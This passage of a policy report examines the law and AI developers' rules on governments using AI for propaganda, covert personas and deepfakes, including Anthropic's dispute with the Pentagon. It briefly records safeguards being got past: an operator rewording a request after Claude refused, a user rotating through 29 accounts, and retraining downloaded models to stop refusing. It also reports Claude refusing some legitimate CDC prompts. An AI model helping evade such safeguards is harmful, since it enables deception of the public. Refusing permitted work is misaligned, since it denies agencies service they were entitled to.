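| Military unit, on a lightly attributed news site | Section 2241a, spending riders and section 397 | Yes, but the Pentagon must manage the risk | Spending money to spread it as propaganda in Ohio | Pentagon inspector general, GAO, armed services committees |
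| CIA, under an invented Peruvian byline | Section 3093 | Yes, if the president approved the operation | Intending it to influence American opinion or media | The president, CIA inspector general, intelligence committees |

The embassy faces the least legal risk because it signed the article and clause (b) of section 1461-1a expressly allows for readers like the cousin. It would have a legal problem if it bought advertisements in Toledo. If it also paid a local columnist to publish the article as his own, the GAO could treat that as covert propaganda, as it did in a similar case in 1987.

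The military unit disclosed its role only on an "About" page. As long as its intended readers are in Peru, the bans on domestic propaganda don't require clearer disclosure. If it aimed the same site at readers in Ohio, the GAO would ask whether they could tell who was behind it. Given the drug office and clean water cases, a link to an "About" page that hardly anyone opens might not be enough, although the GAO could decide that disclosure anywhere on the site was sufficient.

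The CIA's article can also be lawful, even though the agency invented its author and completely hid its own role. The president's approval makes the operation legal under American law, and the ban on influencing Americans applies only if someone intended to influence them. The cousin is unlikely ever to learn of the CIA's role. The congressional intelligence committees should know about the operation, but they cannot veto it and usually have to discuss it in secret.

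The cousin could do very little in any of these cases. Section 1461-1a gives readers no right to sue, and Sager explains that courts generally do not allow First Amendment challenges to the government's own speech. She could complain to an inspector general or ask her representative to request a GAO opinion. The reader in Lima, whom the publishers set out to persuade, has even fewer options.

None of the rules in the table mentions AI, and neither does H.R. 5704. The rules apply to propaganda whether a person or a model wrote it, because they concern what an agency pays for and whom it means to influence. But they don't require an agency to disclose that a model wrote something, or to have a person check it before publication.

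AI agents make intent harder to judge. An officer who chooses a newspaper or buys an advertisement usually leaves a record of the audience he had in mind, but no such record exists for the strangers who reply to an agent. If the agent's operators learn from its logs that a tenth of its conversations are with Americans and leave it running, they could still say that they intended to influence only Peruvians. The statutes do not specify when such knowledge amounts to intent.

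## What do other democracies and international law forbid?

Unlike American law, European Union law requires that people be told when a machine produced what they are reading or watching, or when they are talking to one. But the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security work, and governments usually assign covert influence to the agencies that do that work. International law allows most propaganda in peacetime and a good deal of deception in war.

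### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the Act sets separate duties for "providers", who develop an AI system or put one into service under their own name, and "deployers", who use one. Public authorities can be either, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A foreign ministry that builds its own chatbot is a provider. It must ensure that people know from the first exchange that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. A ministry that makes a realistic video with a commercial generator is a deployer and must disclose that the video is artificial.

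The EU's definition of a deepfake is broader than most people's. It covers realistic images, audio and video of people, places or events that could plausibly exist, if viewers would mistake them for authentic, even if the maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. An AI-generated profile picture of an invented Iranian woman and the PRISONBREAK network's video of an explosion at Evin Prison would both count. An EU ministry would also have to label a synthetic presenter like Ukraine's Victoria Shi. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, and a notice in the terms of use is not enough.

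The rules for text are looser. Deployers must label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must understand the subject and check at least the facts, not just the spelling. If a model later changes the substance, the exemption lapses. The exemption gives ministries a good reason to check their press releases and translations.

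The exemption also helps lightly attributed sites. The European Commission wants the public to be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility, but it accepts disclosure on a website's legal information page. A European ministry could therefore fund a regional news site, have an official check its AI-written articles, and name itself on a page that few readers open. The operators of a covert persona could not use the exemption, because they would have to reveal who was responsible.

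The Commission's guidelines are stricter about AI agents, which must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A government's agent arguing with strangers in Tehran would have to say that it is an AI working for that government, so it could not use a covert persona. But Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might decide that they require more than the law does.

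A labelled message can still be unlawful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A civilian agency that used AI personas to frighten people away from a safe vaccine could well break that ban.

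The EU postponed parts of the Act in July 2026 but left most of these duties unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the makers of existing generators four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output, and delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems much longer. These include systems intended to influence how people vote, which might cover some chatbots that respond to false claims about an election.

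| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful manipulation and deception | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to output | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes and unreviewed text on public matters | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
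| Control the risks of systems intended to influence votes | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, which gives readers more recourse than American law does. Fines for breaching the Article 50 duties can reach €15 million, or 3 per cent of a large company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. For EU institutions, the maximum is €750,000. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a national ministry might not be fined at all.

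### Which uses does the Act still cover?

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission says the exclusion depends on the purpose, whichever organisation does the work. A private contractor running fake accounts for an army's operations would therefore be exempt, while soldiers using the same software for humanitarian work would have to comply.

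The word "exclusively" restricts governments less than it seems to. The Act still covers a commercial model sold to the general public, so the developer must mark its output. But an army may use that model for a military operation without taking on a deployer's duties. Its deepfake might therefore carry a mark that software can detect but no visible label.

All five kinds of use remain covered when a civilian ministry in the EU employs them for ordinary civilian purposes.

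| Kind of use | What a civilian ministry must disclose |
|---|---|
| Attributed drafting and translation | Nothing about AI if a competent person checks the text; synthetic presenters and cloned voices need a label |
| Labelled chatbot | That it is AI |
| Lightly attributed articles | AI involvement in realistic images and unreviewed text |
| Covert personas | AI involvement in realistic faces and in AI-written posts on public matters; automated accounts must also identify themselves as AI |
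| Deepfakes | That the content is artificial, even if the person shown agreed to it |

These duties apply to a ministry based in the EU wherever its audience lives. A French ministry's video for viewers in Mali needs the same label as one for viewers in Lyon. American law, by contrast, depends mostly on whether the government meant to influence Americans.

The hard cases involve civilian ministries that describe their counter-messaging as national security work. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political or social structures. A government could easily argue that countering a Russian influence campaign fits that definition. But the court has held that governments can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A foreign ministry correcting a rumour about grain exports should probably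 have to comply with EU law, while an intelligence service disrupting a plot to sabotage an election has a much better claim to the exemption.

### Fundamental rights and "cognitive warfare"

The AI Act mostly regulates how a government discloses its use of AI. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) examines whether a government should use AI to monitor and answer online speech at all. NATO and its members use "cognitive warfare" to mean campaigns, short of armed conflict, that try to manipulate a whole population's attitudes and behaviour. Researchers have proposed AI systems that would detect these campaigns, write factual replies, make misleading posts less visible or, as a last resort, delete posts and punish their authors.

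Lahmann and colleagues think such systems threaten three groups of rights:

- **Privacy and data protection.** To tell adversaries from everyone else, a detection system needs data about everyone else too. It will also make mistakes, and some people will face false accusations of working for a foreign power.
- **Freedom of expression, information and the media.** The state would be sorting acceptable content from unacceptable content. Even monitoring interferes with these rights, in their view, because officials will feel pressure to act on whatever the software flags.
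- **Democracy and self-determination.** Citizens are entitled to choose their own sources, including sources that a foreign power is using to influence them. People may also speak less freely if they are afraid of making a mistake.

Governments may limit some of these rights. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, serve one of the aims the article lists, such as national security or public health, and be necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights does not accept falsity alone as grounds for restricting a statement, so a government must show what harm it is preventing. Lahmann and colleagues think the evidence for that harm is weak.

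Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a faked recording appeared to show the candidate Michal Šimečka discussing electoral fraud with a journalist. His rival won, but it is very hard to say how much difference the recording made. Many reports treated it as decisive, but Russia had been trying to influence Slovaks for years, and only 18 per cent of them trusted their government. It can also be hard to tell who is behind a false story, since many start at home and foreign governments only amplify them.

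Later experiments show that conversations with AI can change minds more than the article assumed. These results strengthen the case for taking hostile chatbots seriously, but they don't show that hostile campaigns reach enough people to change an election.

A government could invoke the precautionary principle, an EU doctrine that allows action against a potentially serious danger before scientists can measure it. Lahmann and colleagues accept this only if parliament authorises the measures, the measures are proportionate, and a competent authority has first found a crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health. They take this crisis test from the EU's Digital Services Act. Outside a crisis, they think the duties the Act places on large platforms should be enough. They also cite the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who warns that precaution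 can easily give regulators broad political power over speech.

Their argument is strong against mass monitoring and automatic deletion, but weaker against open replies. They list both distributing counter-narratives and blocking accounts as ways of interfering with people's rights. But a ministry that publishes a signed correction doesn't stop anyone from reading or repeating the original story, and requiring the ministry to wait for a crisis would be excessive. A government that posted thousands of unsigned AI replies would be much closer to what they fear, because it could drown out its citizens without deleting any of their posts.

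### Germany, Britain and Canada

German law limits what a government may say to its own citizens, even under its own name. In 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government had broken the constitution by publishing advertisements and brochures that favoured the governing parties before the 1976 election. The government may explain its policies, but it may not use public money to help a party win, and it must be more restrained as an election approaches.

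In 2018, a German court ruled on a case in which the education minister, Johanna Wanka, had used her ministry's website to call for a "red card" for the party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The court held that a minister may correct false claims about the government's work, but has no right to answer unfair attacks with equally unfair ones. This matters for AI counter-messaging because foreign propaganda often overlaps with the views of a domestic party. If a ministry's software automatically answered both the propaganda and the party, the party could take the government to court.

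Britain relies on professional rules. Its propriety guidance says that government communication should be relevant to the government's responsibilities, objective and explanatory, and good value for money. It should not be party political or open to being misrepresented that way. The government communication service's separate policy on generative AI rules out misleading content and requires human oversight of what reaches the public.

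These are good rules, but civil servants mostly enforce them within their own departments. The principles of propriety also don't expressly require a department to name itself on every leaflet. The civil service already had rules on honesty and impartiality when the Home Office did its partly concealed work with Muslim community groups.

Canada tightened its military rules after the pandemic influence plan and the forged wolf letter. In June 2021 the acting chief of the defence staff and the deputy minister wrote that information operations doctrine is aimed at adversaries and has only limited application at home. They criticised commanders for running an information operation in Canada without explicit authority from senior leaders. This makes identifiable people responsible, but it is an internal instruction that later leaders can change, and it protects Canadians while doing little for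 people abroad.

### When does influence become intervention?

The rule of non-intervention is the main protection that international law gives a foreign public in peacetime. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

Persuasion usually falls short of coercion because the audience can still say no. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of cyber operations written by international lawyers, distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism, public diplomacy and propaganda. On that view, an embassy's posts and the slanted articles on Entorno Diario, the Pentagon-linked site for Latin America, are both lawful, even if the site's readers don't know who pays for it.

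Lawyers disagree about whether deception can be coercive. In the traditional view, coercion means forcing a state to act against its will, and a voter who believes a lie has still made a choice. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, has argued that a covert campaign may deprive voters of a free choice because they can't properly assess the source of their information. Jens David Ohlin, another international lawyer, thinks the right to self-determination fits election interference better than non-intervention does. Both are right about what is wrong with covert election campaigns, but most governments have not clearly accepted either argument as law.

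Some governments treat certain kinds of disinformation as potentially coercive. Germany said in 2021 that it might be coercive for a state to use disinformation to incite riots that seriously disrupt a foreign election. New Zealand's example, in 2020, was a prolonged, coordinated disinformation campaign that significantly undermines another country's efforts to protect public health in a pandemic.

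New Zealand's example closely resembles the American campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines, which was coordinated and lasted about a year. But nobody has established that the campaign significantly undermined vaccination, so the Philippines would have difficulty proving its case even by New Zealand's standard.

Calls for revolt are legally riskier than slanted news. The UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states must not incite armed or subversive activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government. The PRISONBREAK accounts urged Iranians to rise up against their government. If a state ran the accounts, their legality would depend partly on whether they called for violence or for peaceful protest.

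### Propaganda for war

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this ban to cover propaganda that threatens or leads to aggression or another breach of the peace that violates the UN Charter. Under that interpretation, the ban does not cover support for a country's right to defend itself. The committee also says governments themselves should refrain from such propaganda.

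An AI-generated video of an invented massacre, made to win support for an invasion, would be a clear violation. A video asking foreigners to support Ukraine's defence would not, though a fake one might be objectionable for other reasons.

Several democracies have limited their obligations under Article 20. The United States does not accept a duty to restrict speech that its constitution protects. Britain and Australia reserved the right not to pass further laws on the subject, and the Nordic countries entered reservations to the ban on war propaganda. These countries were mainly worried about free speech, a concern that is a good reason not to prosecute a newspaper columnist but hardly justifies a government spreading war propaganda of its own.

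### Ruses and perfidy in war

The law of armed conflict permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information, but forbids some kinds of perfidy. The main definition of perfidy, in Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, is leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender is the usual example. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by such means.

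A deepfake of an enemy commander ordering a retreat is therefore probably a lawful ruse. It deceives soldiers about their orders, but it doesn't suggest that anyone is legally protected from attack. Military manuals have long permitted false radio messages and the use of an enemy's own signals, and a cloned voice is a more convincing version of the same trick. The sender must still take care to spare civilians, so a fake order that sent an armoured column through a crowded town could be unlawful.

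A fake order to surrender, like the one RAND's researchers imagined giving in a commander's cloned voice, needs more caution. The deception may be lawful, but soldiers who clearly surrender are protected from attack, even if a fake order persuaded them. A force that used such an order to bring soldiers into the open and then shot them would commit a war crime. A unit should not send the message unless it is ready to take prisoners.

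A deepfake announcing a false truce is much harder to defend. Soldiers who believe it will think the other side has agreed to stop attacking. If the sender uses that belief to kill them, most lawyers would call it perfidy or treachery. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare said it would be treacherous to broadcast that an armistice existed when it did not. It should not matter whether the deepfake shows the sender's president or the enemy's.

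Lawyers are less certain about a false truce that hurts nobody. If a surrounded unit used the deepfake only to escape, the Protocol's ban on perfidy would not apply, because nobody would be killed, injured or captured. An older rule forbids misuse of a flag of truce whether or not anyone is hurt, but it was written for white flags, and it is unclear whether it covers a video.

The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross also disagree about whether troops may capture enemies by treachery. The United States has not joined the Protocol, and it accepts the older ban on killing or wounding by treachery but not an equivalent ban on capture. The Red Cross thinks customary law now bans capture by treachery too, and that this ban binds every state. If the Red Cross is right, American troops could not lawfully use a fake truce even to take prisoners unharmed.

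## What do AI developers allow government customers to do?

Where no law forbids a use, an AI developer's terms may contain the only rule against it. The main developers forbid customers to deceive people, and some expressly ban fake personas, which American law does little to stop the military from using abroad. But developers can grant governments exceptions, seldom publish the details, and often can't see what a military customer does with a model. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which would leave the law as the only limit.

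### What the published rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on influence work. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Customers may not create fake people or media outlets to mislead an audience about who is speaking, or "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence public opinion. They also may not spread content through seemingly independent sites to hide its common source, or publish misleading pages for search engines and chatbots to find. The fake think tank that a marketing firm built for the Israeli government would have broken several of these rules.

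It is less clear how the policy applies to lightly attributed sites. The operators of La Tilde, the Pentagon's site for Latin American readers, could say they concealed nothing because the "About" page names the US government. A critic could answer that they put the disclosure where almost nobody would find it.

A companion help page, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, bars customers from using AI agents to automate influence operations. Special Operations Command asked contractors to supply something very close to automation of this kind.

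OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", as well as foreign and domestic election interference. Customers also may not use someone's likeness or voice without consent in a way that could confuse people about whether it is authentic. The policies don't mention influence operations by name, but OpenAI has long closed accounts for running covert ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines these as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them, and makes no exception for democracies.

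Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, similarly prohibits "frauds, scams or other deceptive actions". Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* reports that the ban extends to deepfakes. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a model that anyone can download, forbids disinformation and impersonation without consent.

None of these rules prevents a foreign ministry from using AI to draft or translate a signed press release. Anthropic's rules on politics were stricter until August 2025, when its *Usage policy update* replaced a blanket restriction with narrower bans on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter targeting, because the old rule had also blocked civic education and policy research. The change was reasonable, but it shows how easily a company can change a limit that isn't set by law.

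### Exceptions for governments

OpenAI requires its own "review and approval" for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. It can also exempt partners from its other rules case by case, but each exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. An army might therefore need permission even to translate its own public statements, and it could ask for an exemption to run fake accounts.

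OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* says the company will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. This list does not include influence operations, and the document says its principles do not categorically exclude intelligence operations or offensive military operations.

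The ban on evading oversight could still matter, because under it OpenAI should refuse to help with a covert campaign that officials were hiding from the congressional committees entitled to know about it. The ban would not prevent OpenAI from helping if the officials had informed the committees.

OpenAI compares its approach to the common law, in which decisions on individual cases gradually clarify the rules. But it promises to share these precedents only "with the company". Courts publish their judgments so that people can criticise them and predict later ones, but outsiders can't do either with OpenAI's decisions.

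Anthropic may agree special terms with "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. An earlier version of its government exceptions let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence but expressly kept the ban on disinformation campaigns. The current policy doesn't list any restriction that every government must accept.

| Developer | Date of the rules | Rule on deceptive influence | Exceptions for governments | What the public can learn |
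|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | No deceit, impersonation or election interference | OpenAI decides case by case | The general principles, but not the precedents |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | No fake personas, fake outlets or concealed sponsorship | Anthropic negotiates them by contract | That exceptions are possible; a lawsuit revealed some of the Pentagon's terms |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | No deceptive actions or deepfakes | None among the examples Google gave when it updated the policy | The general policy |
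| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | No disinformation or impersonation without consent | Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and contractors in November 2024 | Meta announced the exception |

Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work as examples. A separate government contract may set different terms.

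### How developers enforce their rules

A usage policy depends on customers complying with it, so developers also need other ways to stop violations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which can make it refuse a request. Second, monitoring software looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The third layer is the usage policy, and Anthropic can limit or close the account of a customer who violates it.

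Refusals stop some requests. ChatGPT would not help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But a determined customer can often reword the request. Anthropic reported that when Claude identified a document in the Malaysian election operation as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

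Refusals can also obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The district court found that Anthropic worked promptly with the agency to fix this. A ministry trying to rebut a health rumour could have the same problem, because the model has to repeat a dangerous falsehood to answer it.

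Closing accounts works less well when customers can open new ones. One man in Bangladesh, who used Claude to invent news favouring an opposition party, rotated through 29 accounts. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing information. Anthropic found a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about an operator who kept returning to OpenAI's platform.

### Where developers can't see

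Most of this enforcement disappears on military networks. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has software that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. According to the district court, the limits in the Pentagon's usage policy were "purely contractual", and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model. If an officer had asked Claude Gov to write posts for an invented Filipino nurse, the model might have refused, but if it had complied, Anthropic would probably have found out only if the press reported on the posts.

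OpenAI accepts that it may not be able to see all of its customers' highly sensitive work. It proposes that government oversight officials monitor this work instead, using audit logs and software that detects misuse where necessary. This is better than asking a company's staff to inspect military secrets, but it works only if those officials have the power and the will to stop an operation. The U.S. military kept spreading COVID propaganda in the Philippines after promising Facebook it would stop.

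Contractors make responsibility harder to trace. Anthropic's policy applies to people who use Claude through another company's product, as the Pentagon did. OpenAI requires approval for services that give others direct access to its models, but not for every application that includes one. A contractor building an influence tool for the military would still need OpenAI's approval because of the tool's purpose. But OpenAI can't enforce that rule without knowing the purpose, and a marketing firm with a secret client has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

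If a customer downloads the model, the developer has no account to suspend. The licence still applies, but to enforce it the developer must discover a violation and go to court. The customer can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. RAND's interviewees wanted software that runs on a laptop without an internet connection, and a downloaded model suits that need well. The requirement makes military sense, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring how the model is used.

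### Do developers treat allies and rivals alike?

In May 2024 OpenAI closed accounts belonging to STOIC, an Israeli company. STOIC had run several covert campaigns around the world, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). It used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments that appeared on Instagram, Facebook, X and websites. OpenAI announced this action alongside others against Russian and Iranian operations, and said its services had not significantly increased the audience of any of the operations.

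The New York Times reported the following month that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a campaign from STOIC and allocated about $2 million to it. Fake accounts posing as Americans had urged members of Congress to support Israel's war in Gaza. The ministry denied involvement. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI had interrupted a democratic government's covert campaign aimed at the public of its closest ally.

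In 2026 Anthropic also banned an account that it linked, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached the council.

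None of the nine influence operations in that report was American. This may be because American agencies have not used Claude in this way, but Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it could not have seen such work on Claude Gov.

Developers openly favour some states as customers. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but says an alliance is not enough by itself and it will also consider human rights and the quality of oversight. Both companies have nevertheless closed accounts tied to friendly countries when they caught the account holders deceiving people. It is unclear whether they would do the same to the US government, their most powerful customer.

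### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Other American agencies had complained about Anthropic's rules before the Pentagon did. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reported that the company's restrictions on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn, the two discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models. According to the district court, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

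Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told him that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

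Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would give the company the label the government uses for suppliers that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered its staff on 6 March to remove Claude within 180 days.

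The limits that Anthropic defended to the end did not cover influence operations. The court's account does not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to give up, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon's contract still banned covert personas by then. If it did, Anthropic was apparently prepared to drop that ban. The model might still have refused some requests that the contract no longer forbade.

Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another. On 27 August, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and misused the law on supply chain risks. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a different law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.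 The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

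### What staff can use on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and intends it for more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three may handle sensitive but unclassified information. Claude was also due to join, but the dispute ended that plan.

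The Pentagon described the ChatGPT version as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Those tasks are closer to the work in the USAID trial than to a covert campaign. But psychological operations units also plan and write documents, and a program that can draft a logistics memo can just as easily draft a post in an invented person's name.

Hegseth's January memo requires the "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. The contracts for Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok should therefore contain it, regardless of what the developers' public policies forbid. OpenAI's policy says its principles apply to all customers, so the company may have negotiated further limits. Neither the department's announcement nor OpenAI's principles explain whether a soldier is allowed to use the portal to write for a covert persona.

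### What "lawful use" leaves open

A lawful-use clause adds very little to existing law, which the military already has to obey. The clause does let a company object to clearly illegal work, such as covert propaganda aimed at American voters. But US law has almost no rules on AI in influence work and gives foreigners little protection from such work, so the clause permits much more than the developers' ordinary rules do.

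| Kind of use | Anthropic's general policy | OpenAI's general policy | "Any lawful use", for the US military addressing foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed drafting and translation | Allowed | Allowed, with approval for national security work | Allowed |
| Labelled chatbot | Allowed; must disclose that it is AI | Allowed, with approval for national security work | Allowed, even without the label |
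| Lightly attributed articles | Doubtful, if readers would think the site independent | Doubtful, if the small disclosure amounts to deceit | Allowed |
| Covert personas | Forbidden | Forbidden as deceit | Mostly allowed |
| Deepfakes | Forbidden if they mislead | Forbidden without the person's consent if they could mislead | Allowed as a ruse in war; less certain in peacetime |

The rows on covert personas and deepfakes show the largest difference. Someone at an advertising agency who used ChatGPT to invent a Peruvian journalist would risk losing their account. A lawful-use contract would probably allow a military unit to do the same.

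Amodei's point about surveillance also applies to influence. Congress never limited how many fake foreign personas the military may operate, and until recently it hardly needed to, because each one took up an employee's time. AI removes that practical limit. The lack of a legal limit doesn't mean legislators considered a thousand automated personas and approved them.

The department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. The foreign readers of a covert campaign cannot challenge their decision, and a company that cannot see the work cannot check it.

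### Should a company be able to refuse?

The main argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the government but not the staff of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm. OpenAI also says that democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

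This is a good argument against letting a company switch off a model mid-operation because its executives dislike the message, but a weaker one for forcing a company to sell. It also depends on voters being able to hold officials responsible, and covert influence is designed so that few people learn of it. Nor is a defence secretary's demand a decision by Congress, which has not openly debated and authorised AI personas abroad. If it had, the Pentagon could fairly say that Anthropic or OpenAI was overruling the public.

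Companies can ordinarily turn down work they think harmful. A printer can decline to print a forged newspaper, and the government can find another. The district court similarly accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but could not punish one for its opinions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity.

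A developer may also know things about its model that the customer doesn't. It can test how often the model invents facts in Tagalog, for example, or how easily a hostile reader can manipulate it. Refusing a use because the model isn't reliable enough is ordinary engineering caution. A company's staff have no more expertise than anyone else in judging whether a use is morally wrong, but they are still entitled to act on that judgement when deciding how their own work is used.

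Company rules can be useful while the law catches up. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) stressed the importance of the company's campaign for limits on domestic surveillance, given how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect. But many American voters oppose surveillance of Americans. Filipinos who read covert American posts have no comparable group of voters to speak for them, and no company in this dispute made protecting them a condition of sale.

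Another argument is that developers should apply one rule to every state. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports that expose Russian and Iranian operations, which are useful only if readers believe the companies would expose anyone. If a secret exemption for American fake accounts came to light, Russia would have an easy reply, and customers in Manila or Bogotá would have reason to wonder what else the company was helping the US government do.

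OpenAI could answer that democracies deserve more trust because they have courts, elections and a free press. That is a good reason to let a democratic army use a model for translation while refusing the same service to an army that jails its critics. But it doesn't justify different rules about deception, because the audience is equally deceived whichever government is responsible.

The most practical objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the work. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil within six months of excluding Claude, which supports this objection. But the government also found Claude hard to give up. The district court noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after punishing it, and later discussed using the company's newer Mythos model in sensitive work.

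Governments can switch models more easily for influence work than for most other work, because it doesn't need the best model. Even a small downloadable model did well in the persuasion experiments, and writing fake social media comments takes less skill than holding a long conversation. A determined government could therefore run covert personas even if all the large developers refused to help. Refusal could still delay the work, lower its quality, and make the dispute public. Much of what the public now knows about the Pentagon's AI terms came out because Anthropic refused two of them and went to court.

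## Which limits have been proposed, and would they hold?

A developer's terms bind a government only if it agrees to them, so most proposed limits apply directly to governments. The most detailed proposal on deepfakes is *Government Use of Deepfakes*, published in March 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In it, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian list seven factors that officials should weigh before releasing a deepfake.

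| Factor | What officials should ask |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Would it work, and could an honest method work as well? |
| Audience | Would a few people see it or a whole country, and could it reach citizens at home? |
| Harms | Could it hurt innocent people? |
| Law | Does it comply with international law? |
| Target | How prominent is the person it shows? |
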